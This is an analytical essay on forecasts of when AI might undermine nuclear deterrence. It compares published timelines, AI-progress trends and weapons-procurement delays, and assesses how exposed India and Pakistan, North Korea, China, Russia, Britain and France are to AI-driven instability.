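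The best-known date comes from RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which said that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, looked only five years ahead and considered only command systems.

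| Source | Date | Tipping point | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Reiner | By 2030 | Delegation | Period chosen for a workshop |
| Arms Control Association | By about 2035 | A step towards delegation | "Current trajectory" of military AI |
| Pimpale | Mid-2030s for the AI, about 2034 to 2043 for the strike | Capability | AI trends, plus an estimated two to five years of building |
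| Stupples | Mid-2030s | Capability, submarines only | One specialist's opinion |
| Geist and Lohn | By 2040 | All three, especially belief | Period chosen for three workshops |
| Stefanick | Not before about 2045 | Capability, submarines only | Physics of sensors, mathematics of search |
| Sanchez | Highly unlikely in the coming decades | Capability, submarines only | Review of each detection technology |
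| Bradbury and colleagues | 2050s | Capability, submarines only | Chosen decade, then expert judgement |

Some of these dates are compatible. Submarines could stay hidden until 2045, as Stefanick expects, and become easy to detect in the 2050s, as the Australian study forecasts.

### Where "about a decade" comes from

None of these publications calculates that nuclear deterrence has about ten years left. Pimpale comes closest, with a scenario set between 2032 and 2038, when he expects AI to do most software and design work. The midpoint of that period is nine years after 2026, but building the weapons would take longer. Pimpale bases the dates on "current trends of AI progress". He calls his analysis qualitative, partly because much of the information needed for a full calculation is secret.

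Other sources also use a figure of about ten years, but for different things. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that AI would probably enter nuclear command systems "over the next decade". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates ten years to study whether new states could build nuclear weapons in secret. The Australian ocean researchers warned in an article republished by ANU Reporter that their country's planned nuclear-powered submarines might be useful for only "about a decade" before rivals could easily detect them. That decade would begin in the 2040s, and the submarines won't carry nuclear weapons.

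The four figures describe the arrival of better engineering software, the spread of AI through command networks, the length of a simulation and the useful life of a submarine. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that separate studies reached the same answer.

### Expert judgement and chosen horizons

RAND's date of 2040 came from the name of its Security 2040 project, which RAND describes as an effort to analyse security risks in the coming decades. The project's first three subjects were AI, 3D printing and the concept of speed. For the AI study, RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The same discussions might have produced a paper about 2050 if the project had looked ahead to that year.

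Participants broadly agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040, but not on how or why. Geist and Lohn sort their views into three groups. "Complacents" thought that the hardest tasks, such as telling launchers from decoys, would defeat even advanced AI. "Alarmists" feared that AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or that rivals would believe those forces were vulnerable. "Subversionists" concentrated on how easily an enemy could fool the software. Fooling it might protect hidden launchers, but might also help an attacker evade a warning system. Geist and Lohn conclude that nobody can yet predict which of their scenarios will happen, if any.

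Much of this caution disappeared as the finding spread. RAND's press release was headlined *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). Browne's news report, *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, treated the end of a planning period as a possible date for war.

The Australian estimate changed in a similar way. The researchers wrote that "we had to choose a point in the future", and they chose the 2050s. Bradbury, who led the study, later wrote that the submarine era would probably end in that decade. But the study had estimated how likely transparent oceans were by the 2050s, without comparing that decade with the 2040s or the 2070s to find out when the change was most likely. *The strategic role of submarines in the 21st century*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, mentions Bradbury's view but doesn't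 expect the change to come "suddenly, or even soon".

The conclusions of expert workshops also depend on who attends. At RAND's second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed. It thought states could use such methods to hide their launchers. Geist and Lohn add that the AI researchers present were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have under-represented the complacent view.

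Workshop participants thought the riskiest period would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. Risk could then fall as the technology became more reliable and governments learned its limits. If so, deterrence may face several dangerous periods instead of a single deadline.

### Extending the trend in AI

Measurements of AI progress offer a more systematic way to set a date. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length doubles every four to four and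 a half months.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, so going from 16-hour tasks to year-long tasks takes seven doublings. Starting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, doublings every four months would lead to year-long tasks in about July 2028. If each doubling took seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, the date would be April 2030.

This calculation is the best available support for an early date, but it is weak. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so most of the calculation lies beyond the range METR can reliably test. The measure also counts a model as successful if it completes the task half the time, a rate too low to be useful in engineering guidance systems. Progress in software may not carry over to hardware. Pimpale notes that current models are poor at physical reasoning, although he expects companies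 to fix this with better training data.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, supports a much later date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Together these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047, also assuming arrival before 2100.

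Part of the 22-year gap between 2028 and 2050 arises because the two dates refer to different achievements. The 2028 calculation is for AI succeeding half the time at tasks that would take a person a year. For the 2050 date, the institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That includes law, medicine and management, which a state doesn't have to automate to build satellites cheaply. Pimpale's scenario falls between the two, requiring AI to do almost all routine office work and most programming.

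Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. According to Geist and Lohn, the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested in 1950 that research on computer chess would soon lead to machines that could make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. Progress was much slower, and funding collapsed several times in what researchers call AI winters. But in the 2010s a program beat the world champion at Go, a board game far more complex than chess, which astonished even AI specialists.

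Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Judging by recent test results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Pimpale's forecast also looks late by his own measure, the length of tasks models can complete. He starts with models that can do one-hour tasks 80% of the time in 2026, and expects them to handle tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. Three eight-hour days are 24 times as long as one hour, so task length would reach that in fewer than five doublings. Even if each doubling took seven months, models would get there by about 2029.

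Earlier AI would let a state start building sooner, but testing and construction would still take years.

### How long weapons take to arrive

Analysts can estimate that later stage from past weapons programmes. The range is very wide:

- Australia, Britain and the United States set out their submarine plan in March 2023. According to ANU Reporter, the first Australian-built boat should arrive by 2042, after 19 years, and the last three in the 2060s.
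- Russia revealed its underwater drone Poseidon in November 2015, and eleven years later outsiders still dispute its status.
- The US Space Force ordered SpaceX's aircraft-tracking satellites in May 2026 and wants them working by 2028, after about two years.

Software can spread faster because it doesn't require building a shipyard. Mishra and Reiner note that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 did not mention AI. By 2021, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, was already using AI in Pathfinder, a system that combines data from more than 300 sensors. By 2025, the commander of American nuclear forces was telling Congress that his staff would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions.

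Choosing the right precedent is difficult. A constellation of small satellites resembles SpaceX's commercial work more than a nuclear submarine, so two to five years may be realistic. A worldwide network of underwater drones has no close precedent. A disarming strike would also need something close to a complete force, which arrives long after the first unit. If Australia's submarine programme keeps to schedule, its last submarine will arrive roughly 20 years after its first.

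Average procurement times also leave out projects that never worked. In the late 1980s the United States funded the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which was supposed to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile launchers. Nearly 40 years later, there is still no public evidence that any state can reliably find a major rival's dispersed launchers, although a forecast based on a normal procurement time of 10 or 15 years would have predicted success around 2000.

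AI might shorten these delays by helping with design, paperwork and test planning. But RAND assumed at its first workshop that weapons in 2040 would resemble those under development in 2017, because AI can advance much faster than armed forces buy equipment. That assumption has held up well so far, since most of the missiles and submarines due to enter service in the 2030s were already on order or in design before the latest AI models existed.

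### A simulation with a ten-year clock

Allison and Herzog used equations to model how the contest might develop between states trying to build nuclear weapons secretly and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to catch them. They gave evasion a starting score of 20 and detection a starting score of 50, to reflect a general view that detection is currently ahead.

Evasion improves smoothly, because commercial AI, 3D printing and design software keep getting better. After *t* years its score is:

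evasion = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−*g* × *t*))

Here *g* sets the speed of progress, and the ceiling of 120 represents physical limits such as the supply of nuclear material. Detection improves in steps because governments tend to invest after a crisis. Its score rises to 55 in year three and 59 in year seven. When evasion overtakes detection, a secret programme becomes more likely to succeed than to fail.

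| Speed of AI progress | Early doubling time | Year evasion moves ahead | Chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 6.3 | 16% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 4.4 | 23% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.1 | 33% |

Allison and Herzog then assume that more states try to acquire nuclear weapons as their chances of success improve. This raises the chance in the fastest case from 33% to 76%.

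The crossover at 6.3 years depends heavily on the starting score of 20, which nobody has measured. With a starting score of 10, evasion would move ahead after 10.3 years, and with a score of 30, after about four years. The results also depend on how often states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year, based on ten capable states that each have a 0.5% chance. They also calculate a rate of 11% from four programmes uncovered since 1991, although two of those had begun earlier. The higher rate would raise the 16% in the table to about 31%.

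The ten-year limit affects the conclusions too. In one version, governments quickly make three large improvements in detection, which raise its score to 82 by year six. Allison and Herzog report that detection then stays ahead of evasion for the whole decade if AI progress is limited. But under the same equation, evasion overtakes detection about four months after the simulation ends unless detection improves again, so an 11-year simulation would have made the policy look less successful.

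Allison and Herzog say that their model is not a predictive tool, and they use it to compare policies. It is helpful for that. In the model, for instance, when evasion is improving quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier can reduce risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade would. This result depends much less on the exact starting scores than the crossover date does.

The model can't show how long existing arsenals will survive. Hiding a small weapons laboratory from inspectors is a different problem from hiding a submarine from sonar, and a new nuclear state would not make anyone else's missiles easier to destroy. Somebody could build a similar model of hunters and hidden launchers, but would have to choose its starting scores in the same way.

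### A chain from 2030 to 2065

A very simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on its inputs. Suppose a state first needs AI that can do most engineering, and then needs time to build and deploy the weapons and sensors:

year of capability = year AI can do most engineering + years to field the systems

The METR trend supports 2028 as an early date for the first input, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey supports 2050 as a late one. Pimpale's estimate of the mid-2030s lies between them. For the second input, the low value of two years matches the Space Force's plan and Pimpale's minimum. The high value of fifteen years allows for long delays, although it is less than the 19 years before Australia builds its first submarine.

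| AI can do most engineering | 2 years to field | 5 years to field | 15 years to field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 2035 | 2037 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 2050 | 2052 | 2055 | 2065 |

The estimates run from 2030 to 2065. Uncertainty about when the AI will arrive accounts for 22 of those 35 years, and uncertainty about how long the systems will take to field accounts for the other 13. Even if everyone agreed that the AI would arrive in 2035, the estimates would still run from 2037 to 2050.

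To be capable of a disarming strike by 2036, a state would have to field everything it needs within eight years if the AI arrived in 2028, or within one year if it arrived in 2035. The claim that a decade remains before this tipping point therefore holds only if AI arrives well before Pimpale's midpoint or the state starts building before it has the AI.

The nine dates in the table are not equally likely, and the calculation leaves out two conditions that would mostly make the date later. First, a disarming strike needs several abilities at once, so the date depends on the last one to be achieved. If a state could track mobile launchers by 2035 and build an effective missile defence by 2038 but could not find submarines until 2050, the date would be 2050. For the date to be 2030, AI would have to make it possible to find submarines within four years, even though the limits on sound and light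 in seawater have little to do with engineering costs. Stefanick thinks that hunting American missile submarines would require enormous spending with a "highly uncertain outcome".

Second, the state's lead in AI has to last while it builds. If the lead were only seven months, the rival would have the same engineering tools for most of the building period. The year on the left of the table would then mark when an arms race speeds up, and the state might never become able to disarm its rival.

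### Secrecy and forecasts that change behaviour

Better data would narrow these ranges, but governments keep the most useful data, such as the range of their best sonar, secret. A forecast based on public information could predict too late a date if a secret programme has succeeded, or too early a date if secret tests have failed.

Nuclear command systems are hard to assess, even from inside. Writing for the Arms Control Association, Shanahan points out that many military networks outside the nuclear command system feed into it, and he thinks leaders may not know when AI has shaped the information they receive. He also found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, whereas Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been part of them for decades. They seem to disagree largely because they define AI and the boundary of the command system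 differently. Nobody can say exactly when AI's integration into these systems will be complete while specialists still disagree about whether it has started.

Rivals' reactions are an even bigger obstacle. A forecast that Russia's launchers will be vulnerable by 2035 could lead Russia to build more of them, hide them better or station them elsewhere, and the forecast might then prove wrong. Defenders do respond to new threats, though participants in RAND's workshops probably overstated this when they suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart.

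The same forecast could make the belief tipping point arrive sooner. If Russian leaders expected their launchers to become vulnerable in 2035, they might rely more on launch on warning in 2030. Geist and Lohn describe a similar reaction that had already happened by 2018. Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but began developing a new large silo missile, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn attribute the change to fears that American forces could threaten the mobile launchers. Since the Sarmat's silos would probably not survive an attack without active defences, Russia might have to rely on launch on warning.

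Geist and Lohn also modeled attacks on mobile launchers and found that, even with better image recognition, the attacker would need weapons based close by. Rivals could see such a deployment, and a treaty could forbid it. The date when AI could upset deterrence would therefore depend partly on a political decision to base weapons there, which could come in any year or never.

### A range for each tipping point

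These problems rule out a single date, but it is still possible to give a range for each tipping point and state the conditions it depends on.

| Tipping point | Condition | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do most engineering between 2028 and 2035, fielding takes 5 to 15 years, the lead lasts and submarines become easy to find | 2033 to 2050 |
| Capability | The same, but submarines stay hidden for as long as Stefanick expects | Not before about 2045 |
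| Capability | Rivals keep up in AI or adapt faster than the attacker can build | No date |
| Belief | Leaders react to what they fear a rival will be able to do | Possible now |
| Belief | Leaders wait until a rival with advanced AI starts building | 2028 to 2035, using the same AI dates |
| Delegation | Governments use AI throughout warning and advice without separate human checks | About 2030 to 2035 |
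| Delegation | Governments keep checks that don't rely on the same software | No date |

The first capability range begins in 2033 only if four favourable conditions all hold, and the evidence on submarines makes one of them doubtful. A disarming strike against a major nuclear power by 2036 is therefore possible but unlikely. The late 2040s and 2050s are much harder to judge because new kinds of sensors could be invented by then.

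Leaders could come to believe at any time, even now, that AI threatens their nuclear deterrent. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to look effective to be destabilising, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Leaders could react to a rival's budget, a successful test or a mistaken intelligence report.

The delegation range comes from Mishra and Reiner's five-year period and Shanahan's decade, so it is no more reliable than those figures. It also depends on who is in charge. Some of RAND's participants were sure that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine becoming comfortable with it. Geist and Lohn noticed that the difference seemed generational, and they expected the people in command by 2040 to be more willing to give up some control. They also warned that years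 of good results from AI in everyday tasks could lead those people to trust it too much in a nuclear crisis.

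## Which deterrence relationships are most exposed

Some nuclear states have far more reason than others to fear for their deterrent, and Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this will affect how they use AI. A state that is less sure of its second strike may accept a greater risk of malfunction in return for speed or automation. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than other nuclear states do. He thinks the caution of senior American officials and Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fit this pattern, but says the real evidence will come in the years ahead.

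The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe a government's confidence directly. If analysts infer that a state lacks confidence because it automates its forces, the argument becomes circular. They would do better to judge each state's exposure on other grounds, then check whether the exposed states take more risks. The type of government also complicates the test. Horowitz thinks autocrats may favour machines because they distrust their own soldiers, so an autocrat who automated nuclear launch might fear a coup more than a foreign attack.

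Five criteria give a rough measure of exposure:

- How many hidden weapons must survive. One or two may be enough against a rival without missile defence, but a rival with many interceptors raises the number.
- How long leaders have to decide whether a warning is real.
- How far the rival leads in AI and sensors.
- How robust the command links are, and whether one failure could cut them all.
- How far conventional and nuclear forces are mixed. If the same bases or missiles serve both purposes, an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

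### India and Pakistan

Pakistan is more exposed than India. Their nuclear arsenals are similar in size, but Pakistan has no missile submarines and much smaller conventional forces.

India and Pakistan would have very little time to judge a warning. Over short distances, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path takes roughly √(2*R* ÷ *g*) seconds to travel *R* metres, where *g* is 9.8. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 690 kilometres apart, so the flight would take just over six minutes. A missile fired at a target 300 kilometres away would take about four. Even if detecting the missile and sending an order took only two minutes each, a leader would have about two minutes to decide during the longer flight and almost none during the shorter one.

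Launch on warning is hardly practical in South Asia, and software that saved a minute would not change that. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace before it crashed. It carried no warhead and Pakistan did not retaliate, but if Pakistan's leaders had wanted to respond before it landed, they would have had no time to establish that it was unarmed or fired by accident. A government is more likely to make a mistake before any missile is launched, by misjudging what its rival is about to do.

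The conflict of May 2025 shows how India and Pakistan behave under much greater pressure. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Four days of fighting followed. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reports that India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and each attacked the other with drones on a larger scale than ever before. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft on the first day. But India hit targets across large parts of Pakistan, and Clary concludes that Pakistan is seriously vulnerable to Indian air attack.

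Clary found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan, whereas Horowitz's argument implies that a state in this position should take more nuclear risks. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) helps to explain the reduced signalling, drawing on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. Interviewees from both countries thought that neither side had much incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and that leaders could control the escalation. This confidence made the two sides more willing to take risks with conventional weapons, a pattern that scholars call the stability-instability paradox.

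McClafferty borrows a framework that sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentive is to strike first and how well leaders can control events. The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan combined a weak incentive with good control, the safest of the four combinations. AI could strengthen the incentive by helping India track Pakistani launchers reliably, which would give both sides more reason to fire early. It could also make events harder to control by speeding up strikes. After a crisis ends safely, people may also remember having more control than they did, and Clary writes that each side was sometimes surprised by what the other did.

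False information added to the confusion. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in an opinion article, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media after India's strikes on 10 May, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They also dismiss the hotlines between the two countries as inadequate. That seems too harsh, since McClafferty reports that the two armies' directors of military operations used one to agree the ceasefire. But American diplomacy also played a large part, and a future crisis may not have a mediator both sides trust.

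### The claim about strikes on nuclear sites

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in September 2026 that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He also wrote that India "launched such an attack" in 2025, but gave no source. If he is right, this would be the first known case of a danger that analysts usually discuss as hypothetical.

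There is good evidence of an attack close to a nuclear headquarters. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports a Pakistani military spokesman's statement that Indian missiles and drones targeted several air bases on 10 May, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld places the base just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. It describes damage to two roofs and the hangar of a refuelling aircraft, while an Indian officer said the strike hit an operations command centre.

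The evidence that India targeted nuclear forces is much weaker. Rumours spread that it had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, but the Indian air force denied this. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that, based on the information it had, no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation (Marshall, 2025, *Threat of nuclear war brought India and Pakistan back from the brink*). This makes damage to stored material unlikely, but it does not rule out an attack on a headquarters, which would not cause a leak.

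It is also unclear whether autonomous drones did the damage. The Cipher Brief's *Here's Why the Next Clash Between India and Pakistan* attributes the attacks on eleven air bases that night to cruise missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz cite an Indian officer who acknowledged using an AI targeting system, but software that helps choose targets does not make a missile autonomous. The officer claimed the system was 94% accurate. It is unclear what this figure measures, but if it was the chance of identifying each target correctly, an attack on eleven targets would have about an even chance of including at least one mistake.

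At most, we can therefore say that India struck an air base beside Pakistan's nuclear headquarters in a campaign that used some AI for targeting, which is still alarming. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended, and warned both sides against concluding that they can fight without the conflict going nuclear.

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, which could reduce this kind of confusion. Separate units would help India tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones, provided that India can recognise the units and believes that Pakistan keeps them separate.

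There is little sign so far that vulnerability has pushed Pakistan towards nuclear AI. Its diplomats have warned the UN General Assembly about the risks. Nazir and Imtiaz write that India and Pakistan are both adding AI to their armed forces, and that India has moved faster than it publicly acknowledges, including on warships that can carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan has responded to its conventional weakness by threatening early nuclear use. Specialists believe it keeps tight central control in peacetime but might let field commanders act in a crisis. This fits Horowitz's reasoning about risk, but it doesn't involve AI.

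### The Korean Peninsula

North Korea scores badly on every criterion. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts its arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons and its production capacity at another 7 to 18 a year. The low end of the arsenal range matches SIPRI's estimate. At those rates, North Korea would have between about 120 and 260 weapons by mid-2035.

Even the smaller force would be hard to eliminate. If North Korea hid 60 weapons and an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 5%. But these odds depend on crews being able to disperse and still receive orders despite American and South Korean intelligence efforts. Only some of the weapons could reach the United States, but many more could reach Seoul, where a single one would be a catastrophe.

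Under a strategy called Kill Chain, South Korea would strike North Korean missiles that appear to be about to launch. A companion plan threatens the North's leadership with massive conventional retaliation. When South Korea set out Kill Chain in the early 2010s, it aimed to find, identify and hit a target within about 30 minutes, which was plausible against missiles that crews had to fuel before launch. North Korea now has solid-fuel missiles that can be launched much sooner after leaving cover, so South Korean commanders have less time to decide whether a launcher is preparing to attack or taking part in an exercise.

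Pyongyang and Seoul are about 195 kilometres apart, and a missile can travel between them in just over three minutes. Both sides therefore have reasons to act before the other fires. Han describes realistic North Korean exercises that simulate tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean air bases, ports and command centres.

North Korea has also prepared for the loss of its leader. Under its law of September 2022, only Kim Jong Un can make nuclear decisions, but a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the strike would follow an operational plan decided in advance.

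Press reports have since confused this law with the new constitution. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, attributes the automatic strike to the constitution. The constitution's Article 89 is narrower. It gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate a counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026). Despite its headline, Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* also traces the word "automatically" to the earlier law.

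Analysts also disagree about how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) describes a new model of delegation, which North Korea may have adopted to discourage attempts to kill its leadership. 38 North thinks the article probably publicises arrangements that have existed for years. Bulin links the change to American and Israeli operations in early 2026, in which the United States seized Venezuela's president and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader. Those events may explain why North Korea acted in March, but the 2022 law shows that it already feared such attacks. North Korea put the revised constitution online in November 2026, after more than two years without any version online (Cole, *North Korea drops new constitution*, 2026).

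No published text indicates that a computer would fire the weapons. People in the Nuclear Forces Command would presumably carry out the plan, but they would have little room for judgement if they obeyed the law literally. In a chapter of the CSIS collection *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), Shawn Rostker explains that a nuclear state wants its weapons always to fire when the leader gives an order and never to fire without one. Kim's distrust of his own officers favours strict control in peacetime, which may include storing warheads away from missiles, but in war the danger of losing everything in a first strike favours delegating launch authority. Rostker expects the switch from strict control to delegation to be the most dangerous moment.

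Broken communications could trigger that switch by mistake. If bombing in a conventional war had a 5% chance each day of cutting the nuclear command off from Kim, the chance of at least one break over ten days would be about 40%. After a break, officers would have to decide whether Kim was dead or merely out of contact. AI might help them combine scattered reports, but it would lack real examples to learn from, just as missile-warning software does.

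North Korea is the best case for Horowitz's claim, since it is an insecure state that has accepted a dangerous form of automatic retaliation. But there is no public evidence that it has used AI for this. It is also a highly personal dictatorship, so fear of an attack and distrust of subordinates are impossible to separate as motives.

### China and the United States

China's position is much stronger and still improving. It has mobile launchers, missile submarines and more than 100 missiles loaded into new silos. But China needs more surviving weapons than Pakistan does, because it has to get past American missile defences.

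A rough calculation using the 44 American interceptors shows why China might want a larger arsenal. Suppose China has 150 warheads that can reach the United States and a first strike destroys 90% of them. Fifteen survive, and the United States can fire about three interceptors at each. If each shot has a 55% chance of success, the chance of stopping every warhead is about 21%. If China starts with 300 warheads, 30 survive and most face a single interceptor. The chance of stopping them all falls to about three in a million. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently and that China uses no decoys, which would help it further.

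The United States clearly leads in satellites and undersea sensors, but Pimpale estimates that its lead in AI is only a matter of months. China's coastal geography helps the United States track Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints to reach the open Pacific. Horowitz thinks that even at these chokepoints, a tracking network would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. Chinese submarines can also stay in home waters, although some of their missiles could then reach only part of the United States.

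Warning time is a newer concern for China. For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so it did not have to decide within minutes. It is now putting infrared warning satellites into orbit and preparing to launch some silo missiles quickly. A land-based missile from the United States would take nearly 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a nearby submarine could take much less. China's operators would have far less experience with false alarms than American or Russian operators.

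China mixes its conventional and nuclear forces more than the United States does. Its Rocket Force operates both kinds of missile, and one type, the DF-26, can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might attack DF-26 launchers to protect ships and bases in the Pacific. Chinese leaders would then have to judge whether the United States had begun to destroy their nuclear forces. AI that found launchers faster would make this problem worse even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

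China's history counts against a simple reading of Horowitz's claim, because it shows that the size of an arsenal does not reveal how confident its owners are. When China's arsenal was small and vulnerable, it kept warheads apart from missiles and confined launch decisions to a few leaders. Rostker attributes this partly to a less immediate threat and partly to a strategy of assured retaliation, which does not require speed. China now has many more weapons and is moving towards higher readiness. Its leaders may feel less secure because American sensors and defences have also improved. They may also be raising readiness simply because they can now afford the satellites and missiles it requires.

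### Russia and the United States

Russia has the largest arsenal and the widest choice of ways to retaliate. An attacker would have to disable its silos, mobile launchers and submarines at the same time, and Russia could still retaliate after losing most of them. Its main weakness is in AI and sensors, where it may fall years behind the United States.

Russia's command system is unusually well protected by Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership. According to Horowitz, if the General Staff did not respond after a nuclear attack, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the launch order.

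Perimeter may reduce pressure to launch on warning. A leader who believes that retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Perimeter's trigger is also harder to meet than the one in North Korea's law, because the system checks for nuclear explosions as well as silence from the leadership. A conventional attack on a command post could be enough to meet North Korea's condition. But Perimeter depends on old or secret equipment working correctly in circumstances that nobody can fully test.

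A Ukrainian operation on 1 June 2025 showed that parts of the Russian force are easy to reach. Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia in trucks, parked the trucks near several air bases, and launched 117 drones at long-range aircraft standing in the open. One of the bases was in Siberia, thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps ten of those destroyed. The security service said that AI guided some drones along planned routes when they lost contact with their operators.

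This was a serious loss, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could disarm Russia. The aircraft were in known places without shelters, and Ukraine needed long preparation to get near them. Russia's submarines, silos and dispersed launchers were untouched. The attack is more informative about forces that have both nuclear and conventional roles. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy these bombers, since Russia was using the same types to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Russia's published nuclear policy lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Russia did not use them, which suggests that its leaders distinguished between losing bombers to Ukraine and facing an American first strike. They might find that distinction harder to draw if the drones had come from a NATO country.

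Russia and the West think about deterrence differently, which could add to the danger. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes the Russian concept of "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort to influence opponents, in peace and war, by military and other means. Western governments tend to treat deterrence more narrowly. Russia might intend a missile exercise as a warning, but Western software trained to recognise attack preparations could misclassify it as preparation for a strike. Zatsepina makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear command, so this mechanism is plausible but has no known case.

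Russia also doesn't fit Horowitz's claim well. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it had tens of thousands of warheads, and Russia developed the uncrewed Poseidon while it still had a secure second strike. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional weakness, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Perimeter suggests that Soviet leaders feared losing the leadership in an attack. Neither concern is the same as doubting that enough weapons would survive. The claim fits more cases if "confidence" covers all three concerns, but that makes it less precise and harder to disprove.

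### Britain and France

Britain and France each have four missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea. The others may be in port or under repair, at locations an attacker knows. British retaliation therefore depends on a single boat much of the time. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, but these need bases that Russia could attack.

With so few submarines at sea, adding one makes the force much harder to destroy. Suppose Russia has a 5% chance of finding and destroying any one submarine on patrol, independent of the others. It then has a 5% chance of eliminating a force with one submarine at sea, but only a 0.25% chance against a force with two. That 20-fold reduction in risk is more than most improvements in stealth could offer. France reportedly had three submarines at sea in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Britain would struggle to match this, because delayed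 maintenance has left it short of submarines and stretched some patrols beyond six months.

In most other respects the two countries are well placed. Their submarines patrol the open ocean, and a crew that nobody can find doesn't have to fire within minutes. Russia also trails in AI. Britain's sealed letters allow retaliation even if the government has been destroyed. British submarines have to leave from one base in Scotland through predictable waters, but Horowitz doubts that drones and seabed sensors could track them reliably without several other advances.

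Uncertainty is greater beyond the next decade. In *The Sea Got Darker*, Shrikumar expects the next generation of missile submarines, including the British and French ones, to remain in service well into the 2080s. Even if the oceans did not become transparent until the 2050s, these submarines would be vulnerable for half their working lives. Neither Britain nor France has land-based missiles to fall back on.

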